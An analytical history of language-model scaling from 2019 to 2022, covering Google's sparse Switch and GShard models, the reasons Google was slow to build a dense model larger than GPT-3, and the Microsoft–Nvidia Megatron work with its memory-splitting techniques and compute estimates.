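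| Switch-C | Sparse | 1,571 billion | 0.89 trillion | 1.043 |

Switch-C, the most famous of these models, has 2,048 experts in every layer, but it has only 15 layers and they are narrow, so it does about a seventh as much arithmetic on a sequence as T5-XXL. With the same compute, it reached a given loss four times as fast as T5-XXL. The advantage may be slightly larger, because Google had trained T5-XXL on an easier version of the dataset, with duplicated passages that a model could copy.

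#### Unstable training

Sparse models had a reputation for breaking down in training, partly because of rounding errors. Google's chips work faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, but the exponentials in the router's formula magnify small rounding errors. A test model that ran entirely in 16 bits failed to learn properly. GShard had avoided the problem by using 32 bits throughout, which was slower. Fedus and colleagues used 32 bits only inside the router and kept nearly all the speed. They also made the initial random weights about three times smaller to stabilize training.

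With these changes, Switch-C trained without trouble. Switch-XXL, which had a quarter of the parameters but used seven times the computation per sequence, was still unstable at times. The team therefore didn't train it for the full million steps used for T5, although it performed better than Switch-C after the same number of steps. Parameter count evidently wasn't what made training difficult, though two models are too few to establish a rule.

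#### Better at facts than at reasoning

Fedus and colleagues tested whether a lower loss improved what a model could do, mostly by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on examples of a particular task. They stopped training Switch-XXL after about half as much text as T5-XXL was trained on and compared the two.

It did well on questions that require a model to remember facts. It correctly answered 47.5 percent of the trivia questions in TriviaQA, compared with 42.9 percent for the best earlier T5 result under similar conditions. Its gains on two other sets of factual questions were smaller.

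Results on reasoning were mixed. Switch-XXL scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, a collection of difficult language tasks, below T5's 89.3, and the smaller sparse models did no better than dense T5 on some tests of school science questions. But Switch-XXL scored 65.7 percent on a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, up from the previous record of 49.4. Fedus and colleagues concluded that better prediction was helping more on knowledge tasks than on reasoning tasks, and left the reasons as an open research question.

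The two largest models, Switch-C and Switch-XXL, predicted web text about equally well. Surprisingly, although Switch-C has four times as many parameters, it scored 87.7 on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, while Switch-XXL scored 89.6. Switch-XXL does much more computation on every token, which may explain the difference.

#### An uncertain compute total

Estimates of Switch-C's training compute differ by more than a factor of ten. One estimate starts from T5, whose full training run took 4.05 × 10²² FLOP. Switch-C needs 14 percent as much arithmetic per sequence as T5, so training it on the same amount of text would take 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 2 percent of GPT-3's compute. Switch-XXL needs as much arithmetic per sequence as T5 but was trained on half as much text, so the same method gives 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 6 percent of GPT-3's compute.

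Patterson and colleagues put Switch Transformer's training at 8.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 26 percent of GPT-3's. If they multiplied chip speed by training time, as they did for Meena, their total would include the arithmetic used for routing and any steps after the first 500,000, but neither seems enough to explain the difference. A cautious estimate is that Google used between a fiftieth and a quarter of GPT-3's compute to train Switch-C. Even the top of that range is below Meena's 36 percent.

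### Do idle parameters count?

Branwen's technical objection was that a big parameter count is easy to get. *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that researchers had long been able to give a model billions of parameters, for instance with a huge lookup table of word representations. If the experts in GShard were like entries in such a table, its 600 billion parameters would be very weak evidence about scaling.

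In the Switch Transformer results, adding a few billion parameters, most of them unused for any given token, improved prediction more than a threefold increase in computation did, at least at this model size. Switch-Base does exactly as much arithmetic per sequence as T5-Base, but its additional experts lower the loss from 1.556 to 1.306. T5-Large does 3.4 times as much arithmetic as T5-Base and only lowers the loss to 1.350.

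But a sparse parameter improves a model far less than a dense one. Switch-C has about 140 times as many parameters as T5-XXL, yet after 500,000 steps its loss is only 0.052 lower. T5-XXL gained the same amount by training for 500,000 steps instead of 250,000. As a predictor of text, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model resembled a well-trained dense model with a little over 11 billion parameters. That was impressive with a seventh of T5-XXL's arithmetic, but headlines comparing 1.6 trillion with GPT-3's 175 billion were misleading. Branwen was right to exclude such models from his challenge to name a large dense one.

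He also suspected that sparse models would not learn the same interesting things. The results on SQuAD and SuperGLUE partly support this, since Switch's advantage shrank or disappeared on tasks that needed more than recall. They don't settle the question, because neither project tested few-shot prompting, the ability that had surprised people in GPT-3 and mattered most in the argument. Google trained GShard only to translate and judged Switch mainly by fine-tuning. It tested few-shot prompting in a later sparse model, GLaM.

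### A translation tool or a bet on scale

Branwen's other objection, that Google mostly had Google Translate in mind, was probably right about GShard. The model only translated, its training data came from inside Google, and Lepikhin and colleagues thanked the Translate team. They also noted that multilingual models had already proved useful in production.

But Google's researchers said they also chose translation for GShard because it was a convenient way to stress-test very large models. Their software could split dense networks and image models as well as mixtures of experts, so Google could use it for whatever it decided to scale next. GShard calls scaling "a sure-fire approach for better model quality" and reports that the gains had not levelled off. It was posted a month before Branwen wrote that Google Brain did not believe in scaling.

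The Translate explanation fits Switch Transformer much less well. It was a general language model with no stated product, and Fedus and colleagues introduced it by claiming that simple architectures with generous compute, data and parameters beat more complicated algorithms. That claim is close to what Branwen said Google's researchers rejected, though it stops short of the full scaling hypothesis because it does not concern general intelligence. The paper also dates from January 2021, seven months after GPT-3 became public, and cites GPT-3 as an example of success. Shazeer had been aiming for a trillion parameters since 2017, so the goal predated GPT-3, but GPT-3 may well have made it easier to get the chips.

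These projects show that a group at Google wanted bigger models and had worked on them for years. The group differed from OpenAI in its attitude to cost. OpenAI accepted that a larger model would cost more and paid for it, while Lepikhin and colleagues urged people to pursue efficiency alongside size and were pleased that a giant model now took days to train instead of months. Someone who expects scale to produce general intelligence might also want efficiency, but Google chose to train a large sparse model for four days in 2020 when it had the hardware to train one for months.

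This is only mildly reassuring for people worried about a race. Google was learning to run a single model across a thousand chips and writing the software to do it routinely. If its managers later decided to spend as much as OpenAI, Google would already have that experience and software.

### What became of sparse models

By May 2022, others had built sparse models too, including the Beijing Academy with Wu Dao 2.0. That month, Branwen returned to the subject in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He described mixtures of experts up to then as "parlor tricks" for saving compute and impressing people who didn't understand the parameter counts, but he thought the approach might soon become useful. He saw little reason for a model to apply exactly the same parameters to both video and computer code, and a dense model with 100 billion parameters would be too slow for a robot. He doubted that routing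 each token to a separate sub-model was the right way to do it.

Sparse models did become useful. Many of the leading open models of 2025 and 2026 are mixtures of experts, including DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. In notes he added to the 2022 essay, Branwen accepts that the best systems are now sparse but denies that this makes Switch a success. He says the newer models activate many small experts at once, together with a dense core that processes every token, and are "scarcely recognizable" as relatives of Switch Transformer.

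That seems fair to Switch but too harsh on Google's work as a whole. Switch's distinctive simplification was to send each token to exactly one expert, which the designs Branwen describes no longer do. But they still choose among experts and hold far more parameters than they use on any token. They are closer to GShard, which used two experts per token, because they also use several at once. The move towards more computation per token also fits Google's own results, since Switch-XXL scored higher on SQuAD than the much larger Switch-C.

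Google's researchers were therefore right in 2020 that sparse models had a future. That doesn't mean Google was right to train them with so little compute while OpenAI used many times more on a dense model. Sparsity gets more out of each unit of compute, and a lab can use that either to get a better model for the same money or to save money, as Google mostly did in 2020.

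## Why Google had no dense model larger than GPT-3 until 2022

Google's researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and the company designs its own chips for training neural networks. But it did not publish a dense language model larger than GPT-3 until April 2022, almost two years after the GPT-3 paper, when it presented the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. DeepMind, which has the same parent company but ran its research separately from Google's, had published the 280-billion-parameter Gopher in December 2021.

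People who worked at Google have since blamed how it allocated its chips, its fear that a chatbot would say something foolish or harmful, and its failure to take language models seriously enough. Outsiders often add that Google didn't want to risk its search advertising revenue. Nearly all of these explanations date from after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and made Google look slow. The dates and sizes of Google's own models are a useful check on them.

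### What Google trained in the meantime

Google announced LaMDA, the successor to its Meena chatbot, in May 2021. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described it in *LaMDA* the following January. The largest version is dense and has 137 billion parameters, somewhat fewer than GPT-3. This version may not have existed in May, but the project must have been well advanced before the end of 2021, because De Freitas and Shazeer worked on it before they left Google that year.

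LaMDA's training took 57.7 days on 1,024 TPUv3 chips. Each of these chips can do at most 123 trillion operations a second, and the team kept them at 56.5 percent of that speed. The total is

1,024 × (1.23 × 10¹⁴) × 0.565 × (4.99 × 10⁶ seconds) = 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP

which is 13 percent more than GPT-3's. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives a higher figure, 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 674 billion training tokens. To do that much in 57.7 days the chips would have had to run at 88 percent of their top speed, so the lower figure is more believable unless the two papers describe different runs.

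Google had therefore caught up with GPT-3 in compute, though not in parameters, by the time it published LaMDA and probably some months earlier. It had trained Meena for 30 days on the same number of chips as LaMDA. LaMDA's training used more than three times as much compute in less than twice the time, because the chips were idle less. The software that divided LaMDA among the chips was developed from GShard, and Dmitry Lepikhin, who led the GShard paper, also worked on LaMDA.

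In October 2021 Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, announced Pathways, a plan for a single model that could handle many kinds of task and use only the relevant parts of itself for each one. Google gave the same name to the software it was building to run such models on thousands of chips.

GLaM, a sparse language model with seven times as many parameters as GPT-3, followed two months later. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), it beat GPT-3 on quality although its training took 2.8 times fewer chip-years. A comparison of compute is less favorable to GLaM, because Google trained it on TPUv4 chips, which are much faster than the GPUs OpenAI had used. If GLaM's chips averaged the same speed as those that trained PaLM, its training took about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's.

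PaLM was a much bigger commitment. It is dense, and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens:

6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹¹) = 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is eight times GPT-3's compute and more than twenty times Meena's. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) reports that the run used 6,144 TPUv4 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours. If one stage followed the other, training took 64 days and must have begun by the end of January 2022. The team also needed time to test the model and write a long paper, so training more likely began in 2021.

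| Model | Type | Parameters | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Public date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Dense | 175 billion | 1 | May 2020 |
| LaMDA | Dense | 137 billion | 1.1 | Announced May 2021, paper January 2022 |
| GLaM | Sparse | About 1.2 trillion | Roughly 1.2 | December 2021 |
| PaLM | Dense | 540 billion | 8 | April 2022 |

Google could have matched GPT-3 much sooner. At the speed they reached in December 2019, the 1,024 chips used to train Meena would have taken 84 days to do GPT-3's training. At the speed reached in LaMDA's training, they would have taken 51 days. A model of GPT-3's size would also have required good software for splitting it across chips, but Google was writing that software in early 2020. A company-wide shortage of hardware therefore doesn't explain the delay, though limits on how much any one team could use might.

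### A market for chips

David Luan gave the best-known account of how Google divided its chips. He had been vice president of engineering at OpenAI, then led Google's work on large language models for about a year before founding the start-up Adept in January 2022. In a 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he described the Brain Credit Marketplace, in which Google Brain gave researchers credits to buy time on chips at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job, Luan said, "had to convince like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work".

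If twenty researchers hold equal shares of a cluster and one wants all of it for two months, the other nineteen would each lose two months of experiments, and perhaps a paper, for a model that would mostly build someone else's reputation. Any of them can refuse. A market in computing time suits many small projects, and Google Brain had produced a lot of good research from small groups choosing their own problems, but it makes it hard to find out what happens when one project gets nearly all the computing power.

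Luan thought a research leader should work more like an investor, moving resources to the few ideas that were succeeding and closing down others. He said Google could have given Shazeer half of its TPUs, and that OpenAI would then have lost. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The run took 405 GPU-years according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, or about 15 days with every GPU in use. Google trained LaMDA on about a tenth as many chips, which took almost two months.

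Luan was still at OpenAI when it trained GPT-3, so he only saw Google's market from the inside afterwards, around 2021. He also had a company to promote, and in the same interview he predicted that newer firms would beat the established labs by being more focused, as OpenAI had beaten Google. He said that during GPT-3's training he woke up stressed every day because Google had the chips and the inventors of the underlying technology, and Shazeer had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model. He assumed that OpenAI was probably duplicating Shazeer's work. So in the year when Branwen was arguing that Google didn't believe in scaling, at least one senior person at OpenAI expected Google to scale up.

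When Latent Space put this account to Dean in February 2026, he said he would "somewhat agree", and that he had written a one-page memo saying "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Google was developing language models in one part of the company and models that handled both text and images in others, while DeepMind had its own projects, including Chinchilla and Flamingo. This divided the best people as well as the chips. Dean proposed a single joint model, which became Gemini.

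Dean was one of Gemini's leaders when he said this, and an account in which his memo fixed the problem makes him look good. But blaming fragmentation doesn't obviously protect him, because he had been in charge of much of the fragmented research.

The memo's date makes it hard to attribute the whole delay to Google's divided efforts. DeepMind published Chinchilla and Flamingo in the spring of 2022, so Dean probably wrote the memo around then or later. By that time, Google had already trained PaLM on 6,144 chips while its efforts were still divided, so the division did not make training a model of that size impossible.

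Even so, Google's published work suggests a divided organisation. Between December 2021 and April 2022 it presented a sparse model (GLaM), a chatbot (LaMDA) and a dense model (PaLM), each trained in a large, separate run. LaMDA and GLaM together used more than twice GPT-3's compute. If Google had used all of that compute to train one dense model, it could have passed GPT-3 in both size and compute before PaLM.

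The market also existed only because managers allowed it. Shawn Wang, one of the podcast's hosts, suggested to Dean that if a company believes scaling is important, concentrating its chips is a decision for the whole organisation. I think this is right, so the way Google was organised doesn't fully explain the delay. Someone must have decided to give PaLM thousands of chips for two months, and nobody at Google had made a decision on that scale for a language model in 2020.

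### Fear of what a chatbot might say

Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave a second explanation at Stanford in December 2025. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google "for sure messed up" and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". His account agrees with what the Meena team's product manager and Shazeer had already said about Google's refusal to release that chatbot.

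The fear was reasonable, and the LaMDA results help show why a larger model would not have removed it. Thoppilan and colleagues compared versions with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. The larger ones gave more sensible, specific and interesting replies, as Meena's makers would have expected. But without further training they were hardly any safer, because a model trained on the public web also learns from the many insults and prejudices there.

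The team improved safety with much less human work. Crowd workers held thousands of conversations with LaMDA and labelled its replies for safety and several measures of quality. Google then trained LaMDA to predict these labels. To answer a user, LaMDA generated several replies, discarded those it rated unsafe and returned the one it rated highest among the rest. The team also trained it to consult a search system, a calculator and a translator before answering factual questions.

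The extra training worked well, using labelled data that amounted to less than 0.001 percent of the original training text. Thoppilan and colleagues estimated that a model without it might have to be several orders of magnitude larger for its replies to make sense as often. But LaMDA still fell short of people on safety. After the extra training, outside sources supported 73 percent of its replies that made factual claims. In one demonstration, LaMDA answered questions as Mount Everest, and about 30 percent of its replies contained facts that nobody could trace to a known source.

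For an executive worried about Google's reputation, scaling made the chatbot more fluent without fixing its faults. A model that cost eight times as much might even be worse in one respect, because people would be more inclined to believe it. Such caution about products could have weakened the case for a giant training run, although none of the insiders quoted here makes that connection.

However, caution about releasing a chatbot didn't stop Google from training large models. Google trained LaMDA and PaLM without planning to release them to the public right away. It announced its public chatbot, Bard, only in February 2023, ten months after it published PaLM.

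Caution explains much better why Google released a chatbot so late. Fox Business reported that Bard was based partly on technology De Freitas and Shazeer had worked on, and Google announced it just ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Google had evidently lacked the will to release a chatbot more than the means to build one. Mogg writes in Digital Trends that the two men left because Google's reluctance to take a chance on their work had discouraged them. Google's advertisement for Bard then contained a wrong answer, which an executive called "an innocent mistake". Quartz reports that she and her colleagues had to follow the instruction "quality over speed, but fast".

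Fox Business attributes Google's caution to years of internal arguments over bias and accuracy, and to the firing of an engineer. He had published a conversation in which LaMDA generated false claims that it was conscious. But Google fired him in 2022, after publishing PaLM, so the incident can only have influenced later decisions.

#### Search revenue

A related theory is that Google was protecting its search business. Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside its search results. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives them less reason to click, and each answer costs more to produce than a search result. Fortune (2023) observed that Microsoft, which sells workplace software, had a clear reason to add OpenAI's tools to its products, while the benefits to Google were less obvious.

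Protecting search revenue is a plausible reason for Google to have hesitated over a public chatbot, but the direct evidence is poor. Luan, Dean and Brin didn't mention it in the explanations above. Dean and Brin might have preferred not to, but Luan had left Google and had no obvious reason to leave it out. In his memo about Meena, Shazeer had used the same facts to argue the opposite, predicting that a chatbot would replace search and earn trillions. Like the fear of embarrassment, the theory is also about releasing a model rather than training one. Google could have trained a 200-billion-parameter dense model in 2020, learned from it and kept it away from search, as it later did with PaLM.

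### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

In late 2020 Google's managers were fighting with some of their own researchers about large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* The paper warned that ever larger models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from training text too vast for anyone to check, and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for signs of understanding.

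Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She replied with conditions for doing so, and in December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Fortune wrote that Google "ousted" researchers who were examining the technology's risks, which is closer to her account.

Dean defended the decision, telling staff that the paper left out relevant research, including work on making large models more efficient and on reducing bias. The dispute was partly about scholarship and partly about whether Google's internal reviewers had followed a fair procedure. Still, Google would have had less reason to fight publicly over a survey of large language models' faults if it had regarded the models as a curiosity.

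The dispute is weaker evidence of Google's interest in GPT-3-sized models. Google was already using BERT, a language model with a few hundred million parameters, to interpret search queries, so criticism of language models affected its main product whether or not it planned to build a giant one. The dispute also took place in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 became public, and managers who cared about large models by then may have cared much less in May.

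Google's leaders were cautious about releasing chatbots but apparently quite willing to defend research on large models against critics inside the company, so the episode also doesn't fit neatly with the idea that they were simply cautious. A research director could easily hold both views, because what to release to the public is a separate question from what scientists may study.

Energy use may have affected the kind of model Google preferred. In April 2021 Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, found that training GShard had taken about 45 times fewer processor-years and 55 times less energy than training GPT-3. The comparison favored Google, because GShard could only translate. GLaM, released later that year, was a fairer comparison, and it still took 2.8 times less energy to train than GPT-3 while scoring higher.

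### Did Google doubt scaling?

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford that the company hadn't taken the transformer "all that seriously" and "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute". He considered OpenAI's decision to do so a very smart insight.

But he was speaking mainly about the period after the 2017 transformer paper, and he had given up his executive job at Google's parent company in December 2019, before GPT-3 came out. He also risked little by admitting the mistake in December 2025, when Google was competitive again and could treat it as history. His words are good evidence about the attitude of Google's leaders in the late 2010s, but only indirect evidence about 2020 and 2021.

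Some of the people below him clearly didn't share that attitude. Shazeer told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025), that predicting the next word had struck him as "the best problem in the world" when he saw early neural language models. His reasoning was close to the scaling hypothesis: the problem is simple to state, the web supplies almost unlimited training data, and a system that predicted words very well could do almost anything. He said this in hindsight, after Google had brought him back to help lead Gemini, but he had been stating the goal of a trillion parameters in his papers since 2017.

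Dean, Google's most senior AI researcher, had a good deal of authority and also believed in scaling, at least in some form. He told Latent Space that he had wanted to train larger neural networks on more computers since he began working on them at Google in late 2011. So the delay can't be explained by saying that the researchers believed in scaling and the managers didn't.

Google's lack of a large dense model was partly a matter of taste. Dean's approach to scaling differed from OpenAI's. Pathways was supposed to be a single model that handled many tasks and used only a small part of itself for each, and in his published comparisons Dean stressed how much energy sparse models saved. Someone with these priorities would have seen repeating GPT-3 in 2020 as an expensive way to build something inelegant, and would have funded GShard, Switch Transformer and GLaM instead.

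Google's preference for sparse models explains only part of the delay. PaLM was dense despite its full name, Pathways Language Model, and its training probably overlapped with the publication of GLaM. Some people at Google evidently still wanted to know what a very large dense model could do, and by then they could get enough chips to train one.

The dates fit an organisational explanation best. Google had researchers who wanted much larger models, and its managers would give a project a thousand chips for a month or two, as they did for Meena and LaMDA. But until about 2021, none of those managers thought a single dense model was worth taking several thousand chips away from everybody else. This can be called mild disbelief in scaling, since even a manager who expected scaling to work could think it wasn't important enough to overrule a system in which every researcher got a share of the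 chips.

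## Microsoft and Nvidia, from Megatron-LM to Megatron-Turing NLG

Microsoft's Turing-NLG, announced in February 2020, was the largest dense language model before GPT-3, with 17 billion parameters. Microsoft trained it partly with software from the chip company Nvidia, whose own Megatron-LM had reached 8.3 billion parameters in 2019. The two companies later built a dense model three times the size of GPT-3 together. But Microsoft did more for scaling by supporting OpenAI than by building its own models. It invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in July 2019 and built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

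### Why a large model doesn't fit on one chip

Memory had limited the size of Google's Meena, and anyone using Nvidia's GPUs had the same problem. The V100, the GPU that Nvidia and Microsoft used in 2019, came with up to 32 gigabytes of memory. Storing a model with 7.5 billion parameters as 16-bit numbers takes 15 gigabytes, at two bytes each. Training it takes eight times as much, or 120 gigabytes, as Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft explained in *ZeRO*.

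Each training step produces a gradient for every parameter, a number that indicates which way to adjust it and how strongly. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, to steady the adjustments. Many adjustments are too small to register in a 16-bit number, so Adam applies them to a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter. The sum is:

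| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | For 7.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The parameter, 16-bit | 2 | 15 GB |
| Its gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 15 GB |
| A 32-bit copy of the parameter | 4 | 30 GB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 30 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 30 GB |
| Total | 16 | 120 GB |

That is nearly four times the memory of a V100. The GPU also needs room for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass reuses. Discarding most of them and recomputing them later saves memory but requires about a third more arithmetic. Even GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 24 gigabytes before activations, and standard software ran out of memory at around 1.4 billion parameters.

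### Ways to split a model

The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes different examples. After each step, the GPUs average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. This speeds up training but doesn't solve the memory problem, because each copy still takes 120 gigabytes.

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) at Nvidia used tensor parallelism in *Megatron-LM*, splitting each layer across several GPUs. For example, a feed-forward network might use one matrix to expand 1,000 numbers to 4,000 and a second to shrink them back to 1,000. With eight GPUs, each holds an eighth of both matrices. It computes 500 of the 4,000 numbers and multiplies them by its part of the second matrix, which gives a partial result for all 1,000 outputs. The GPUs then add up their partial results. Nvidia divided the matrices so that no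 GPU needs another's 500 numbers, which makes this addition the only communication in the forward pass.

The GPUs still have to exchange data in every layer, so they need very fast connections, which they have inside a single server but usually not between servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers with Nvidia's software, each GPU ran at less than 5 percent of its top speed.

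Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication. One group of GPUs holds the first few layers, the next group holds the following few, and each passes its results on as on an assembly line. The drawback is idle time, since the last stage has nothing to do until the first results arrive and the first stage finishes early. Dividing each batch into small pieces reduces the waste. For p stages and m pieces, the fraction of time spent working is

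efficiency = m / (m + p − 1)

With 35 stages, the GPUs work 3 percent of the time with a single piece and 88 percent of the time with 240 pieces.

ZeRO keeps data parallelism but removes the duplication. Each GPU still processes its own examples, but it permanently stores only a share of the numbers in the table above and exchanges the rest with other GPUs when needed. Microsoft's researchers did this in three stages. For 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, the memory needed on each GPU is:

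| What the GPUs divide among themselves | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary data parallelism) | 120 GB |
| Adam's averages and 32-bit copies | 31.4 GB |
| Those and the gradients | 16.6 GB |
| Those, the gradients and the parameters | 1.9 GB |

The first two stages need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, and the third needs about 50 percent more. With all three, a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 GPUs, taking up 16 gigabytes on each. Training such a model could still take more than a year, so Rajbhandari and colleagues first built the parts needed for models with about 100 billion parameters.

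Microsoft's researchers had run models of up to 170 billion parameters, almost the size of GPT-3, by the time they revised their paper in early 2020. These runs were speed tests and didn't produce a finished model. The software reached 15 petaflop/s on 400 GPUs, and at that rate GPT-3's training would have taken eight months. So when OpenAI published GPT-3, Microsoft already had software of its own that could handle a model that large, but its researchers didn't have a cluster big enough to train one quickly.

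### What Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG were for

Nvidia trained its 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs, splitting each copy of the model across eight of them. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 512 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, or 157 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, this required 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a fortieth of GPT-3's compute. At the speed Shoeybi and colleagues reported, training took a little over nine days.

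They also trained smaller versions for the same number of steps. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a story passage, accuracy rose from 45 percent with 355 million parameters to 62 percent with 2.5 billion and 67 percent with 8.3 billion. The second gain was much smaller than the first, even allowing for the smaller proportional increase in size. Before GPT-3, results like this had made Branwen suspect that the gains from scaling were shrinking.

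Another of Nvidia's experiments, however, supported further scaling. Earlier researchers had found that versions of Google's BERT got worse beyond about 340 million parameters. Nvidia's team fixed this by rearranging two operations inside each layer, and their versions kept improving up to 3.9 billion parameters. A design fault had caused the apparent limit to scaling. Shoeybi and colleagues named further scaling as a promising direction for research.

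Microsoft announced Turing-NLG on 10 February 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020). Microsoft used Nvidia's training schedule so that its results would be comparable with Nvidia's. That schedule implies a training compute of 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 5 percent of GPT-3's. ZeRO let Microsoft train the model on 256 GPUs instead of the 1,024 it would have needed with Nvidia's software alone.

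Microsoft built Turing-NLG for commercial use. In *Turing-NLG*, the team described itself as an applied research group that improved products such as Bing, Office and Xbox. It wanted the model to summarise documents and emails, help people write, and answer questions in full sentences. The team had noticed that larger models trained on more varied text did better on many tasks with fewer labelled examples, so it thought training one big central model would be more efficient than training a separate model for each task, especially as labelled examples are expensive.

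The team believed in scaling three and a half months before GPT-3, but its belief concerned costs and product quality, not general intelligence. Microsoft gave only a small group of academics access to a private demonstration.

### Kevin Scott's email

In a June 2019 email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models. The email is the best evidence of what Microsoft's leaders thought. Quartz reported that the US Justice Department released it, heavily redacted, as part of its antitrust case against Google.

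Scott admitted that he had been dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing over game-playing programs. He began to take them seriously when they used the infrastructure they had built for those programs to make language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

Scott's example was BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, but Microsoft took about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into products and move on to bigger ones. Scott could see the results in Gmail's auto-complete and in Google Search, which had gained ten percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked. He wrote that Microsoft had very smart machine learning people, but in small teams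 with constrained ambitions, and that the company was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

Scott wrote this in private, before anyone knew the outcome, so it deserves more trust than what people at Google recalled years later. But he had a reason to exaggerate, because he was apparently arguing for a deal with OpenAI.

Nadella's reply suggests that he was already convinced when Scott emailed him. He wrote the same day that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. Scott's subject line began with "Re:", so he was probably continuing an earlier discussion. The email is therefore better evidence of why Microsoft's leaders wanted the deal than of when they decided on it, although Confino (2024), in Fortune, credited the exchange with kick-starting Microsoft's investment in AI.

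Thirteen months before Branwen wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in scaling, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, named both labs alongside OpenAI and said that the scale of their ambition was driving the design of everything from data centres to chips. Scott was judging from outside, as Branwen was, and he meant ambition in computing rather than a theory of intelligence. But he knew Google's language models from trying to reproduce one, and he did not think Google was neglecting scale.

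### The deal and the supercomputer

Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in OpenAI on 22 July 2019, less than six weeks after the email. According to Microsoft (2019), the companies would jointly build new supercomputing technology, OpenAI would move its services to Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for selling the results.

The announcement refers repeatedly to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI the most important technological development in human history and said that Microsoft was helping to build the supercomputers for it. In its own announcement, OpenAI (2019) promised a platform "which will scale to AGI". Nadella spoke more modestly of combining OpenAI's technology with Azure's supercomputers and making AI available to everyone, and didn't mention AGI.

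Microsoft also had an ordinary business reason for the deal. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft to invest $1 billion in OpenAI* (2019) opened by noting that Microsoft was gaining a prominent cloud customer. OpenAI would train and run its models on Azure, so some of the money would presumably return to Microsoft as payment for computing. Even if scaling had disappointed, Microsoft would have learned to build a large AI supercomputer, which it could rent to others. A billion dollars was also about 5 percent of Microsoft's annual research and development spending, by Jones's figures. The investment shows that Microsoft's leaders thought OpenAI's approach might well succeed, but they didn't need to be sure of it.

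The supercomputer was ready within a year. The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* reported on 19 May 2020 that it was a single system with 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs, built with and for OpenAI. Microsoft designed and deployed it in six months, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It’s Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI*. Data Center Dynamics quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI had learned enough to ask what its "dream system" would look like, and that Microsoft was then able to build it.

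Nine days after that announcement, OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper. Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers* quotes Scott confirming in 2024 that the machine had trained GPT-3. The GPT-3 run, which Microsoft hosted for OpenAI, used about twenty times as much compute as Microsoft's own Turing-NLG.

Google Brain's researchers would have had to persuade about twenty colleagues to give up their chips for a run like this. OpenAI had a contract, and no team at Bing or Office had to pay for OpenAI's machine out of its own budget. Scott wrote that Microsoft's teams were small, with constrained ambitions, and would have to learn how to scale up even after getting more resources. His account suggests why Microsoft found it easier to fund an outside lab.

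### Megatron-Turing NLG

Microsoft and Nvidia announced their joint model on 11 October 2021, in Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2021). Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) published a full account under almost the same title the following January. The model is dense, with 530 billion parameters, and they trained it on 270 billion tokens:

6 × (5.3 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹¹) = 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP

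That is 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, and about a third of what Google used for PaLM soon afterwards.

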